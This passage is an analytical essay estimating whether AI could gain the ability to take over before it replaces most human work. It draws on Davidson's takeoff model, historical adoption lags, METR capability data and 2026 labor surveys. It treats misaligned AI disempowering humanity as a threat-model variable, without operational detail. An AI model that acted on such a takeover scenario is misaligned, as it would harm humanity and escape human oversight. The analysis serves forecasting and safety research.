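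Surveys do not give a reliable value for *L* either. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring deployment as well as capability, so the 69-year gap would look like an adoption lag. But they also cite the gap as evidence that answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, which means it is not a reliable measure of how long firms would take to adopt AI.

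### Where the model is too simple

The model treats *L* as fixed, but better AI might shorten it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that sufficiently capable systems could help with their own deployment. The effect depends on when they start helping. On the eight-year curve, AI does 16 percent of the work in 2032. Suppose AI with takeover capability appears that year and adoption immediately speeds up to the pace of the two-year curve. AI then reaches half of all work in nine months instead of three years. The window is much shorter, but it still exists because adoption speeds up only once a takeover is already feasible.

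To prevent a window altogether, AI has to speed up adoption before it is able to take over. If adoption had followed the two-year curve from 2031, AI would already have been doing half the work in 2032. Christiano expects something close to this, since he thinks each version of AI will spread and change the economy before a substantially better one exists. So evidence about the adoption of today's AI, or of slightly better AI, is more useful for judging whether there will be a window than speculation about how fast a superintelligence could reorganize a factory.

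The model also treats *S* as independent of adoption, but AI systems may get the access they need for a takeover only when firms and governments deploy them. In that case, slow adoption would delay *S* too, and the window could shrink or disappear.

*S* and *D* are also correlated, because the same research brings both closer. Suppose each date has a standard deviation of five years. If the dates were uncorrelated, their difference would have a standard deviation of about 7.1 years, and a five-year lag would give a 76 percent chance of a window. With a correlation of 0.82, the standard deviation of the difference falls to three years, and the chance rises to the 95 percent calculated above. The more closely the two capabilities arrive together, the more the order of events depends on the lag. This fits Kokotajlo's case in which all the important skills are closely related.

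People disagree about whether *L* is connected to the speed of AI progress. According to Sarma and colleagues, people who expect a gradual takeoff generally think capability and its economic effects will move together. People who expect a rapid one think they could separate, with fast progress inside laboratories and little visible change outside. A single value of *L* can represent either view, but it isn't evidence for either.

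### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's model of takeoff covers capability in far more detail than the timing model does, but it leaves out the adoption lag. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) measures takeoff as the time it takes for the share of cognitive tasks that AI could "readily automate" to rise from 20 to 100 percent. Cognitive tasks include the thinking involved in physical jobs, such as a plumber's decision about how to fix a leak.

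Here, AI can "readily" automate a task if organizations could profitably make the engineering and workflow changes it requires, and could finish them within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as it would take to replace everyone who does the task. Organizations don't need to have actually made the changes. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half goes to workers, so AI that could readily automate 20 percent of tasks could add about $10 trillion a year if firms used it wherever it was profitable.

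The calculation works like dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is the extra "effective compute" that developers need to train the stronger AI. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for how efficient the algorithms are:

effective compute = algorithm quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess was that the stronger AI would need 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as much effective compute as the weaker one, though he thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible. He admitted that the evidence, which included comparisons of human and chimpanzee brain sizes, was weak. In a simple version of the model, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a 10,000-fold increase takes about eight years.

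That simple version leaves out AI's contribution to its own development, which the full model adds. If AI takes over a share *x* of the tasks in some activity, people can concentrate on the rest, and total output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*). AI that did half the tasks would at least double output. Output could rise further if developers ran enough copies of the AI to do far more of its tasks than people ever had, but the tasks that only humans could do would increasingly limit it. Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck gives an upper limit of 1/(1 − *x*)³, which is eightfold when AI does half the tasks.

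The same formula applies to research on algorithms and chips, so AI progress speeds up as AI automates more of the research. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, this feedback shortens takeoff from about 12 years to about five. He then ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs. The median was 2.9 years, and 80 percent of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, he kept a median of three years but widened the range to between 0.3 and 20 years.

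*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides for a talk on the model, lists among the model's limitations that it "assumes no lag between developing and deploying AI". Inside AI companies, the feedback works only if researchers use AI for research, so any delay in adopting it would slow progress in AI capabilities. Davidson didn't expect a long delay there, because AI research and chip production don't deal with the public and so face less regulation and less resistance from customers. In the wider economy, the model assumes that firms use each new ability as soon as it exists, and Davidson thought its growth figures were probably much too high. In the median results, world output doubles every 2.4 years when full automation of cognitive tasks is two years away, and every 0.7 years when it is one year away.

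A window becomes more likely if adoption lags are short inside AI companies and long elsewhere. Quick adoption by researchers would bring *S* forward, while slow adoption by everyone else would delay *D* + *L*. But a delay that also affected AI companies would not necessarily lengthen the window. If slow adoption in laboratories postponed both *S* and *D* by two years, the window would stay the same length.

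Davidson's results also allow a rough estimate of the break-even lag. Davidson believes that by the end of takeoff, AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to, so *S* would come no later than that. *D* can't come before the start of takeoff, because AI can then do only 20 percent of cognitive tasks, which is not most paid work. *S* − *D* is therefore at most the length of takeoff, and any longer adoption lag leaves a window. On the median estimate, a lag of more than three years would be enough. If robots took longer to master physical work, *D* would be later and the window longer. But at the slow end of Davidson's range, takeoff lasts 20 years, so a lag of five or ten years would not guarantee a window.

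This reasoning depends on Davidson's belief about what AI could do by the end of takeoff, which is a judgment rather than a result of the simulations. He notes that the framework can't directly predict when AI could kill everyone. It also assumes that capability improves continuously, though he thought there was roughly a 6 percent chance of a large jump instead. A jump that carried AI past both capabilities at once would make *S* and *D* nearly the same date, and even a short lag would then leave time for a takeover before AI replaced human workers.

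Davidson reached a conclusion close to the argument for a window. He thought deployment lags made the time from AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to world output to AI being able to kill everyone "plausibly negative". That is, AI might become able to kill everyone while it was still doing less than a fifth of the world's work.

The full version of the study, the *Takeoff speeds report*, describes an extreme case in which regulation keeps AI from having almost any economic effect until a misaligned AI forcibly disempowers humanity. This is essentially Yudkowsky's forecast, although the report's framework is much closer to Christiano's. The report also considers that more advanced AI may spread faster. For example, suppose AI that can do 20 percent of tasks appears in 2030 and takes five years to spread, while AI that can do all of them appears in 2033 and takes two. Both would transform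 the economy in 2035, even though the capabilities arrived three years apart, and a takeover could have been feasible for up to two years before the effects appeared in economic data.

Since 2023, AI has improved faster than the inputs to Davidson's model implied. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares later data with Davidson's forecast and with the earlier forecast it built on, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. But they expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200 percent. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it grew about 10.7-fold. When John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model in 2025, the estimated date of human-level AI moved from 2043, Davidson's original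 median, to 2030.

An earlier date does not by itself make a window more or less likely. If *S* and *D* both come 13 years earlier, *D* + *L* − *S* stays the same. A faster takeoff does matter, because a shorter adoption lag is then enough to leave a window. At 3.6-fold growth a year, effective compute takes about seven years to increase 10,000-fold, and at 10.7-fold growth it takes just under four, even before AI helps with the research. Similarly, when Davidson assumed that human-level AI would need far less computation to train, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. The newer figures leave the value of *L* open, because faster progress in algorithms does not show how quickly a hospital or a construction company would reorganize its work around AI.

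## Why adoption takes years, and whether advanced AI would shorten the delay

Suppose a model can answer a hospital's phones, book appointments and write referral letters. Several things still have to happen before the hospital hires fewer secretaries. A company has to turn the model into a product that works with the hospital's records and makes so few mistakes that nobody needs to check its work. The hospital then has to buy the product, reorganize the office around it, and work out who is liable if a referral goes missing.

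Most of these steps belong to the adoption lag, but improving reliability is part of reaching displacement capability. If a secretary has to check everything the product does, it can't yet do the secretary's job. In the timing model, improving reliability brings *D* closer, while the other steps determine *L*. The two delays look the same from outside because in both cases an impressive model exists and people still do the work.

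### From a capable model to a displaced worker

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish *invention*, the development of new AI methods, from *innovation*, the development of products that use them, and *adoption*, the decision to use a product. They use *diffusion* more narrowly than most economists do, to mean the slower changes in organizations, laws and norms that come with adoption.

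Products take time to develop because a model that passes a test may still be bad at the job. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests recall of memorized information, which is a small part of practicing law. *Lab vs. Life*, a post on the Second Thoughts blog about Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, quotes their example of a sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Developers may also lack the information they need to fix such problems, because companies keep much of it secret and nobody has written down much of the rest.

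A manager then has to decide that the product is worth buying, which means it must cost less than the wages it saves. Even people who already have a product may not use it. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically. Habit can therefore delay adoption for a year, but a small change to the product can sometimes end the delay almost at once.

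Reorganizing work is harder to predict because many people have to agree on it. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernizing it have become obvious. Law also delays adoption. A doctor can let AI transcribe notes or suggest a second diagnosis, but malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage the doctor from handing over the decision. Yudkowsky expects rules like these to hold back most of AI's economic effects.

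Finally, a firm may stop hiring long before it dismisses anyone. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes how law and consulting firms might keep their senior staff and hire far fewer juniors. If a firm hired and fired no one, and a tenth of its remaining staff left each year, it would take about six and a half years to lose half its workforce, even if AI could do every job from the first day.

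### Why jobs can last until AI is almost perfect

The software engineer Andre Infante, in *When Will AI Transform the Economy*, distinguishes the hardest task a model can sometimes do from the easiest task it sometimes fails. In people the two are fairly close in difficulty, but language models can solve problems that most people can't and still make mistakes one would expect from a young child. Infante uses a simple model of a translation firm to show why the mistakes matter more for employment than the successes.

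The firm translates nonfiction books of about 5,000 sentences. A person takes 300 hours to translate one at $60 an hour, which costs $18,000. Machine translation costs almost nothing, but checking it against the original takes a person 100 hours, which costs $6,000, plus extra time to redo each wrong sentence. The firm can also publish the machine's version unchecked, but then each wrong sentence costs it $50 in lost future business, a figure that Infante admits is arbitrary.

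Suppose redoing a sentence takes as long as translating it from scratch. If the machine mistranslates a share *e* of the sentences, a checked translation costs $6,000 + $18,000*e* and an unchecked one costs $250,000*e*. The cheapest option then changes with accuracy as follows.

| Sentences the machine gets right | Cheapest option | Cost per book | Human hours per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Human translator | $18,000 | 300 |
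| 50% | Machine, with human checking | $15,000 | 250 |
| 90% | Machine, with human checking | $7,800 | 130 |
| 97% | Machine, with human checking | $6,540 | 109 |
| 99% | Machine alone | $2,500 | 0 |

The machine becomes useful when it gets roughly a third of the sentences right. From there until about 97.4 percent, the human hours spent on each book fall gradually. Above that, it is cheaper to accept the remaining mistakes than to pay someone to look for them, so the hours fall abruptly from 108 to zero.

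Translators keep their jobs during the long middle stage only if lower prices bring in more work. At 97 percent accuracy, a book takes 109 hours of their time instead of 300, so the firm would have to translate 2.75 times as many books to employ as many people as before. Such growth can happen. Infante points out that compilers greatly reduced the hours programmers needed to write most software, and demand for programmers then soared. Once nobody checks the translations, however, translating more books creates no work for translators. Employment could therefore hold steady or even rise for years and then collapse.

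When mistakes are more expensive, the collapse comes later. If each wrong sentence cost $500, the firm would keep its checkers until accuracy reached about 99.76 percent, or 12 wrong sentences per book instead of 129. Driving is an extreme case. Waymo, the self-driving car company, could complete demonstration drives without human intervention in 2010, but it took about 15 years to become reliable enough to remove the safety monitor from the car. Until then the technology saved no labor, because someone still had to sit in the car and pay attention. Some human work may remain even after that. A reader of Infante's essay pointed out that in 2023 Waymo's rival Cruise still had remote staff, each monitoring 15 to 20 cars.

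Infante grants that the drop would be less sudden in real jobs, because some sentences are harder than others and human translators also make mistakes. But the model explains how AI can be very impressive and still displace few people. It also implies that Waymo spent most of its fifteen years working toward displacement capability rather than waiting for adoption.

Infante guesses that the AI revolution will take about 15 years, but would not be shocked by 10 or 30. The guess is based on measurements by the evaluator METR, which showed that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about twice a year. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so 15 years may be too long. However, METR counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time, and in the translation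 model, people still have to work 250 of the 300 hours when the machine is right half the time.

### Electric motors and the measured lags of other technologies

Economists who expect slow adoption often point to the electrification of American factories. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that a factory probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling power. In most factories at the time, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Electric motors provided about 0.3 percent of the power for factory machinery in 1889, and steam still provided around 80 percent at the turn of the century. Electricity's share was just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*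 (David and Wright, 1999).

Electric motors therefore took about 36 years to go from first use to supplying half of factory power. On a logistic curve, a rise from 50 to 80 percent in ten years implies that going from 10 to 90 percent takes about 32 years, four times as long as on the slow curve in the earlier examples.

Part of that time was a wait for better and cheaper technology. Before 1885 most motors had less than one horsepower, and in the early 1890s steam was still cheaper in plants that used a lot of power. Electrification sped up considerably only after 1914 to 1917, when the price of electricity from utilities fell substantially. But David and Wright attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to the existing factories, which were designed for steam or water power and still worked, so it didn't pay to replace them early.

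Many owners who did buy motors used them to turn the old shafts. In some textile mills, a single large motor drove more than a thousand looms through the same belts and pulleys as before. The big gains came later, when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then build lighter, single-story factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and change one department without shutting down the whole plant. Manufacturing output per unit of labor and capital had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Electrification was only part of the cause. Real wages also rose by 50 to 70 percent in about a decade as mass immigration ended, and employers became more selective about whom they hired.

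A company that adds a chatbot to its existing procedures resembles a mill that used an electric motor to turn its old shafts, and it may have to wait just as long for the larger gains. But firms have a much stronger reason to hurry than mill owners had. A mill owner had already paid for the steam engine, so scrapping it early saved only its running costs. A firm has to pay its workers every month, so if AI could do their jobs for less, the firm would save money from the first month. However, firms have also invested heavily in software, training and procedures that assume human staff.

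Studies of many technologies find long lags as well. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated when 15 technologies reached each of 166 countries over two centuries, and found an average delay of 45 years after invention. Their 2008 draft had an average of 47 years and a median of 35. Steamships and railroads took about a century to reach half the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. For every ten years later that a technology was invented, the delay was 4.3 years shorter on average, and this acceleration began long before computers. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended the work to 31 technologies and found that the lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000.

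These figures measure when a technology arrived in a country, not when most people there used it, so none of them is an adoption lag in the timing model's sense. Comin and Hobijn infer the date of arrival from the shape of the growth in use. They estimate that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, 25 years after its first steamboat patent, but that doesn't mean steam carried most American cargo in 1813. AI can skip most of the delay before arrival, since people in many countries can use a new model on the day its developer releases it. It can't skip the rise from first use to heavy use, which can take much longer. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use technologies only about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones do.

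The history of electric motors is therefore more relevant to the window than the 45-year average. Adoption can lag by decades when firms have to rebuild their workplaces, but we can't tell from this history whether AI would require such rebuilding.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the historical pattern. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that people will decide how it spreads and that the usual obstacles will limit its speed. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they put electricity and the internet in the same category.

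They argue that developers have to learn from real use. The game-playing system AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player after a few hours of playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed two decades because they had to learn on real roads. If most work resembles driving, each generation of AI has to spread before developers can build a much better one, so slow adoption also delays capability. This argument now looks weaker for tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and much of programming, where AI has improved very quickly. It is more convincing for work such as running an organization, where practice in a laboratory is a poor substitute for experience.

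Their other main argument is that better AI can't remove obstacles outside the AI. Earlier technologies have already sped up the parts of a job that were easy to speed up, so the remaining slow parts are often held up by regulation or other people. They also object to adoption figures based on access rather than use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently had only about 200 million a year later. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

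The argument doesn't require AI progress to stall. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new nonprofit research organization, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects. Their main example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years. If discovery took four years and testing took eight, AI that made discovery instantaneous would shorten the process by only a third.

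Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard these bottlenecks as fixed. They want to know whether computer simulations could replace some tests on people and whether regulators could work differently. Some of their recommendations could make their forecast less accurate, because a government that followed them might shorten the lag considerably. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In the 2025 guide, they acknowledged that this would make their thesis more likely to be wrong, though they doubt that such automation would lead to superintelligence.

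Decades of slow adoption would leave plenty of time for a window, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect one. They think people can keep control of AI without solving the alignment problem, and that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They point out that someone can consistently accept their economic argument and reject their safety argument. That person would have reason to expect an especially long window, in which people can't reliably control very capable AI but still run the economy for decades.

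### Why advanced AI might spread much faster

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first but speed up later. The strongest reasons to expect this concern how AI itself could reduce the obstacles to adoption.

A software company can give a new model to all its customers at once, without building a factory or shipping a machine. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this removes a step that slowed earlier technologies, although they think it has made diffusion only slightly faster. More capable AI could also help with installation. OpenAI currently sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models to their work. An AI system that was a good enough engineer could do this at thousands of companies at once, reading each company's files, writing the software to connect its databases, testing the result and training the staff.

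*Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI might adapt to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies forced companies to redesign jobs around them. Factories, for example, needed new layouts to get the most out of electric motors. A company might not need to reorganize at all to use a "drop-in remote worker", researchers' term for an AI system that could use the same email and spreadsheets as an employee and attend the same meetings.

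Competition could push the remaining firms to adopt AI sooner. *Lab vs. Life* mentions nimble startups, lightly regulated countries, and companies that ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws. But competition also takes time. If firms that rely on AI start with 1 percent of a market and double their share every year, they need six years to reach 64 percent. Competition works much faster if established firms respond by adopting AI themselves, but it has little effect where a regulator keeps new firms out.

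The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that people use slow diffusion as an excuse for what AI can't do. Companies hire people constantly, even though hiring is expensive and they often can't tell in advance who will be good. If AI systems were like human workers on a server, they would be easier to hire than people. They could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes, and once one copy had learned a job, every other copy could have the same skill. So if companies are not hiring AI for most jobs, the most likely explanation is that it can't do them.

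Patel thinks the most important ability current AI lacks is learning on the job. Human employees improve by paying attention to corrections and to how colleagues work. Tawil explains that current models have some working memory but don't update in response to feedback, which keeps them from picking up the unwritten knowledge that many jobs require.

If Patel is right, we can infer from today's slow adoption that *D* has not arrived, but very little about how long *L* will be. For example, suppose impressive models appear in 2026, AI learns to work like an employee in 2032, and firms then take two years to adopt it. Someone looking back from 2034 might describe an eight-year adoption lag, but for six of those years AI could not yet work like an employee. If takeover capability arrived in 2033, the window would last one year. A forecaster who correctly put *D* in 2032 but set *L* at eight years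 would expect a window of seven years.

Patel's argument is convincing for office jobs that a firm would give to a remote contractor. It is less convincing for other jobs, because even for a person, being able to do a job isn't always enough to get hired. A surgeon who trained abroad may be excellent and still have to wait years for a license. Courts, insurers and managers know what to do when an employee commits fraud or injures a customer, but they would have to work this out for AI. Replacing most of the staff would also change an organization much more than hiring one person does, and the employees who would have to teach the AI their jobs have good reasons not to cooperate.

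Like Davidson, Ajeya Cotra expects adoption to be quick inside the AI industry, where the staff already know the tools. Cotra has estimated that the industry would lag by no more than about two years. But AI could still improve a lot in that time. If the length of the tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a hundredfold in two years.

### Published estimates of the delay

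Tawil sorts forecasters partly by how soon they expect AI to replace workers. The "alarmed", including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expect it to replace a large part of white-collar labor over roughly the next decade. Amodei has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Anthropic sells AI to the firms that would have to adopt it, so he knows the market well but has a commercial interest in the forecast. The "patient", including Narayanan and Kapoor, expect AI to take at least several decades to spread through the economy.

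| Who | What the figure covers | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Adoption within the AI industry | About 2 at most |
| Amodei, as cited by Tawil | Loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs | 1 to 5 |
| The "alarmed", in Tawil | Replacement of a large part of white-collar labor | About 10 |
| Infante | The whole AI revolution | About 15 (10 to 30) |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformative effects on the economy and society | Decades |
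| Fink and colleagues | Arrival of post-2000 technologies in a country | 15 |
| Devine; David and Wright | Electric motors, from first use to half of factory power | 36 |
| Comin and Hobijn | Arrival of 15 technologies in a country | 45 |

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Only Cotra estimates *L*, and only for one small industry. Amodei's forecast includes any further improvement that AI needs before it can do the jobs, so the adoption lag it implies is shorter than five years. Infante's 15 years also include the time AI needs to become reliable. Nobody in the table estimates how long the whole economy would take to adopt AI that could already do most paid work, which is the estimate the timing model requires.

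### Which kinds of work would lag for years

A short lag is most plausible for work that people do entirely on a computer, where mistakes do little harm and the law doesn't require a human. Examples are translation of ordinary documents, routine customer support and much of software development. Once AI can do such work without supervision, a firm can switch within months and start saving on wages immediately. A lag of more than about two years would be surprising for this kind of work. The slow adoption of current tools is weak evidence for a longer lag, because people still have to check much of what these tools produce.

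Law, accounting and finance are in between. Much of the work is digital, but a single error can cost a company millions of dollars, and clients and courts want someone to hold responsible. Most likely, a few senior people will approve work done by AI while firms hire fewer juniors. Senior people who really check the work are still doing an important part of it, but if they only sign it, realized displacement is much greater than job numbers suggest. A lag of several years is plausible, but it depends more on liability rules than on technology, and a legislature could change those rules quickly.

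The evidence for a lag of many years is strongest for hospitals, construction, transport, power supply and much of government. Organizations in these sectors often have to replace expensive equipment, get official approval or run trials that take years. Automating many of their jobs would also require robots, which companies have to manufacture and maintain, so the adoption of electric motors is a more relevant precedent than the adoption of chatbots. Advanced AI could design better robots and prepare applications to regulators, but it couldn't make concrete set faster or force an agency to decide.

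The lag for the whole economy depends on how much of its work has a short lag and how much has a long one. Suppose AI becomes able to do all work in 2030 and to take over in 2032. If 40 percent of the work has a one-year lag and 60 percent has a ten-year lag, people still do most of the work in 2032, and the window for a takeover before AI does most of the work stays open until 2040. If the shares are reversed, AI does most of the work from 2031, so that window never opens. People would still run the hospitals, building sites and power stations until 2040, because that work has the ten-year lag.

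## The gap in 2026, across the economy and inside AI companies

By November 2026, the best public AI models could complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than three working days. But in a survey that ended in January 2026, about nine in ten executives reported that AI had not changed employment at their firms, and about as many reported no change in productivity. This gap is partly due to an adoption lag and partly due to work that the models can't do yet.

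### What the best models can do

A model's *time horizon*, as METR defines it, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled humans who tried the same tasks. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold a year.

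The speed of this growth is better established than the exact horizons. METR estimates how long each task takes a human by averaging the successful attempts, and treats that estimate as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in these estimates, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical skilled people, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

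Models did worse when a task required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success may take years to confirm. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are getting better at hard-to-score tasks too. But most managers, lawyers and officials spend much of their time on decisions that nobody can check automatically, so a long time horizon in software doesn't show that displacement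 capability is close.

### How much people use them

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory at Anthropic compared what language models could do in each occupation with what people use Claude for at work. They began with a US database of the tasks that make up about 800 occupations. An earlier study by Eloundou and colleagues had scored each task 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of doing it, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. Massenkoff and McCrory checked which of the feasible tasks appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude. They gave full weight to tasks that Claude carried out automatically and half weight to tasks where it assisted a person, then averaged the results, weighting each task by the time workers spend on it. They call the result *observed exposure*.

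In computer and mathematical occupations, the feasibility score was 94 percent and observed exposure was 33 percent. Observed exposure was much higher in some individual jobs, at 75 percent for computer programmers and 67 percent for data entry keyers. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, had no observed exposure. One feasible task, authorizing drug refills for pharmacies, never appeared in the data. A language model could probably speed this up, but law, software or the need for a human check may prevent its use.

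Firms' own reports suggest that AI use is widespread but light. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked with central banks to get high response rates and asked the same questions in each country. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, most often to generate text. More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but average use was only an hour and a half a week. More than 90 percent reported no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 percent reported no effect on sales per employee.

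Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, describe adoption more cautiously. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review of evidence mostly completed in June, they conclude that AI use is growing rapidly but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. This is compatible with the 69 percent figure if many of the firms counted as users have a few employees who occasionally ask a chatbot to draft an email. Estimates of adoption depend heavily on the definition of use and on the sample, since larger firms are more likely to use AI. Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

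### What has happened to jobs

If AI had already displaced many workers, unemployment should have risen most in the occupations that use it most. Massenkoff and McCrory used the US government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI and the 30 percent with none. The gap between the two groups had grown only slightly since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and the increase was indistinguishable from zero.

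They estimate that their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it could miss a smaller one. If AI had caused a recession for office workers as severe as that of 2007 to 2009, unemployment in the exposed group would have doubled from 3 to 6 percent, which the method would have detected. However, it can't detect harm that AI does to both groups equally, and it misses people who stop looking for work, because they don't count as unemployed.

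Young workers are the main exception to the reassuring picture. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 6 to 16 percent in exposed occupations. They attributed this mainly to slower hiring rather than dismissals. Massenkoff and McCrory, using different data, also found that young workers' rate of starting jobs in highly exposed occupations was 14 percent lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, while their rate in unexposed occupations stayed at about 2 percent a month. The drop was only just statistically significant, and workers over 25 had no such decrease.

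One would expect junior hiring to slow at the start of displacement. But young people who don't get jobs exposed to AI may have taken other jobs, stayed where they were or returned to school, and Massenkoff and McCrory caution that surveys measure job changes poorly. Two datasets agree, so the slowdown in junior hiring is fairly likely to be real, but it is less clear how much of it AI caused. Carollo and colleagues reach a similar view of the wider evidence. They find some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, describe the overall effects as small and somewhat mixed, and expect most of the transition to come later.

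The executives don't expect a sudden change either. On average they predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent, which would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries. American employees, asked the same questions, expected AI to *raise* employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives know their own firms best, which is reasonable for their current plans but much less so for the effects of models that don't exist yet. The survey also ended before any of the models that METR tested in November were available.

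### Why the measured gap is not the adoption lag

The gap between 94 and 33 percent is a difference between two shares of tasks in a single period, so it cannot be directly converted into an adoption lag, which is measured in years.

This measure counts a task as "feasible" if a language model could double the speed of doing it, so a person may still do half the work. If AI exactly doubled the speed of tasks that fill 94 percent of a programmer's time, the job would still require 53 percent of the original hours. A firm might employ fewer programmers, but it would still need some. The ratings also reflect what language models could do in early 2023, so they omit many abilities that models have gained since.

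Observed exposure can also understate or overstate how much workers use AI. It covers only Claude, so it misses everyone who uses ChatGPT or Gemini for the same task. But a task counts as covered once enough people use Claude for it, even if most of the workers who do that task still do it by hand. That helps explain how programmers can have 75 percent coverage without a visible rise in unemployment.

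A job can also survive after AI has learned most of its tasks, because the rest of the work may depend on the remaining ones. Economists call this the O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Massenkoff and McCrory cite work by Gans and Goldfarb suggesting that AI might affect employment in such jobs only once it has made some progress on every task. Employment could hold steady for years and then drop, as in Infante's translation model.

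Tests that resemble real jobs confirm that part of the gap is due to AI's limited ability. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis, at a quality that a paying client would accept. Human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects when the benchmark came out. Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent, which means it still failed on about five in six projects. The best models have improved since then, but in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work done by staff at the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

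An adoption lag can't explain these failures, because the evaluators were already using the models. In the timing model, the failures are evidence that *D*, the date of displacement capability, has not arrived for much digital work. The lag has begun for tasks that AI can already do well, which may include authorizing drug refills.

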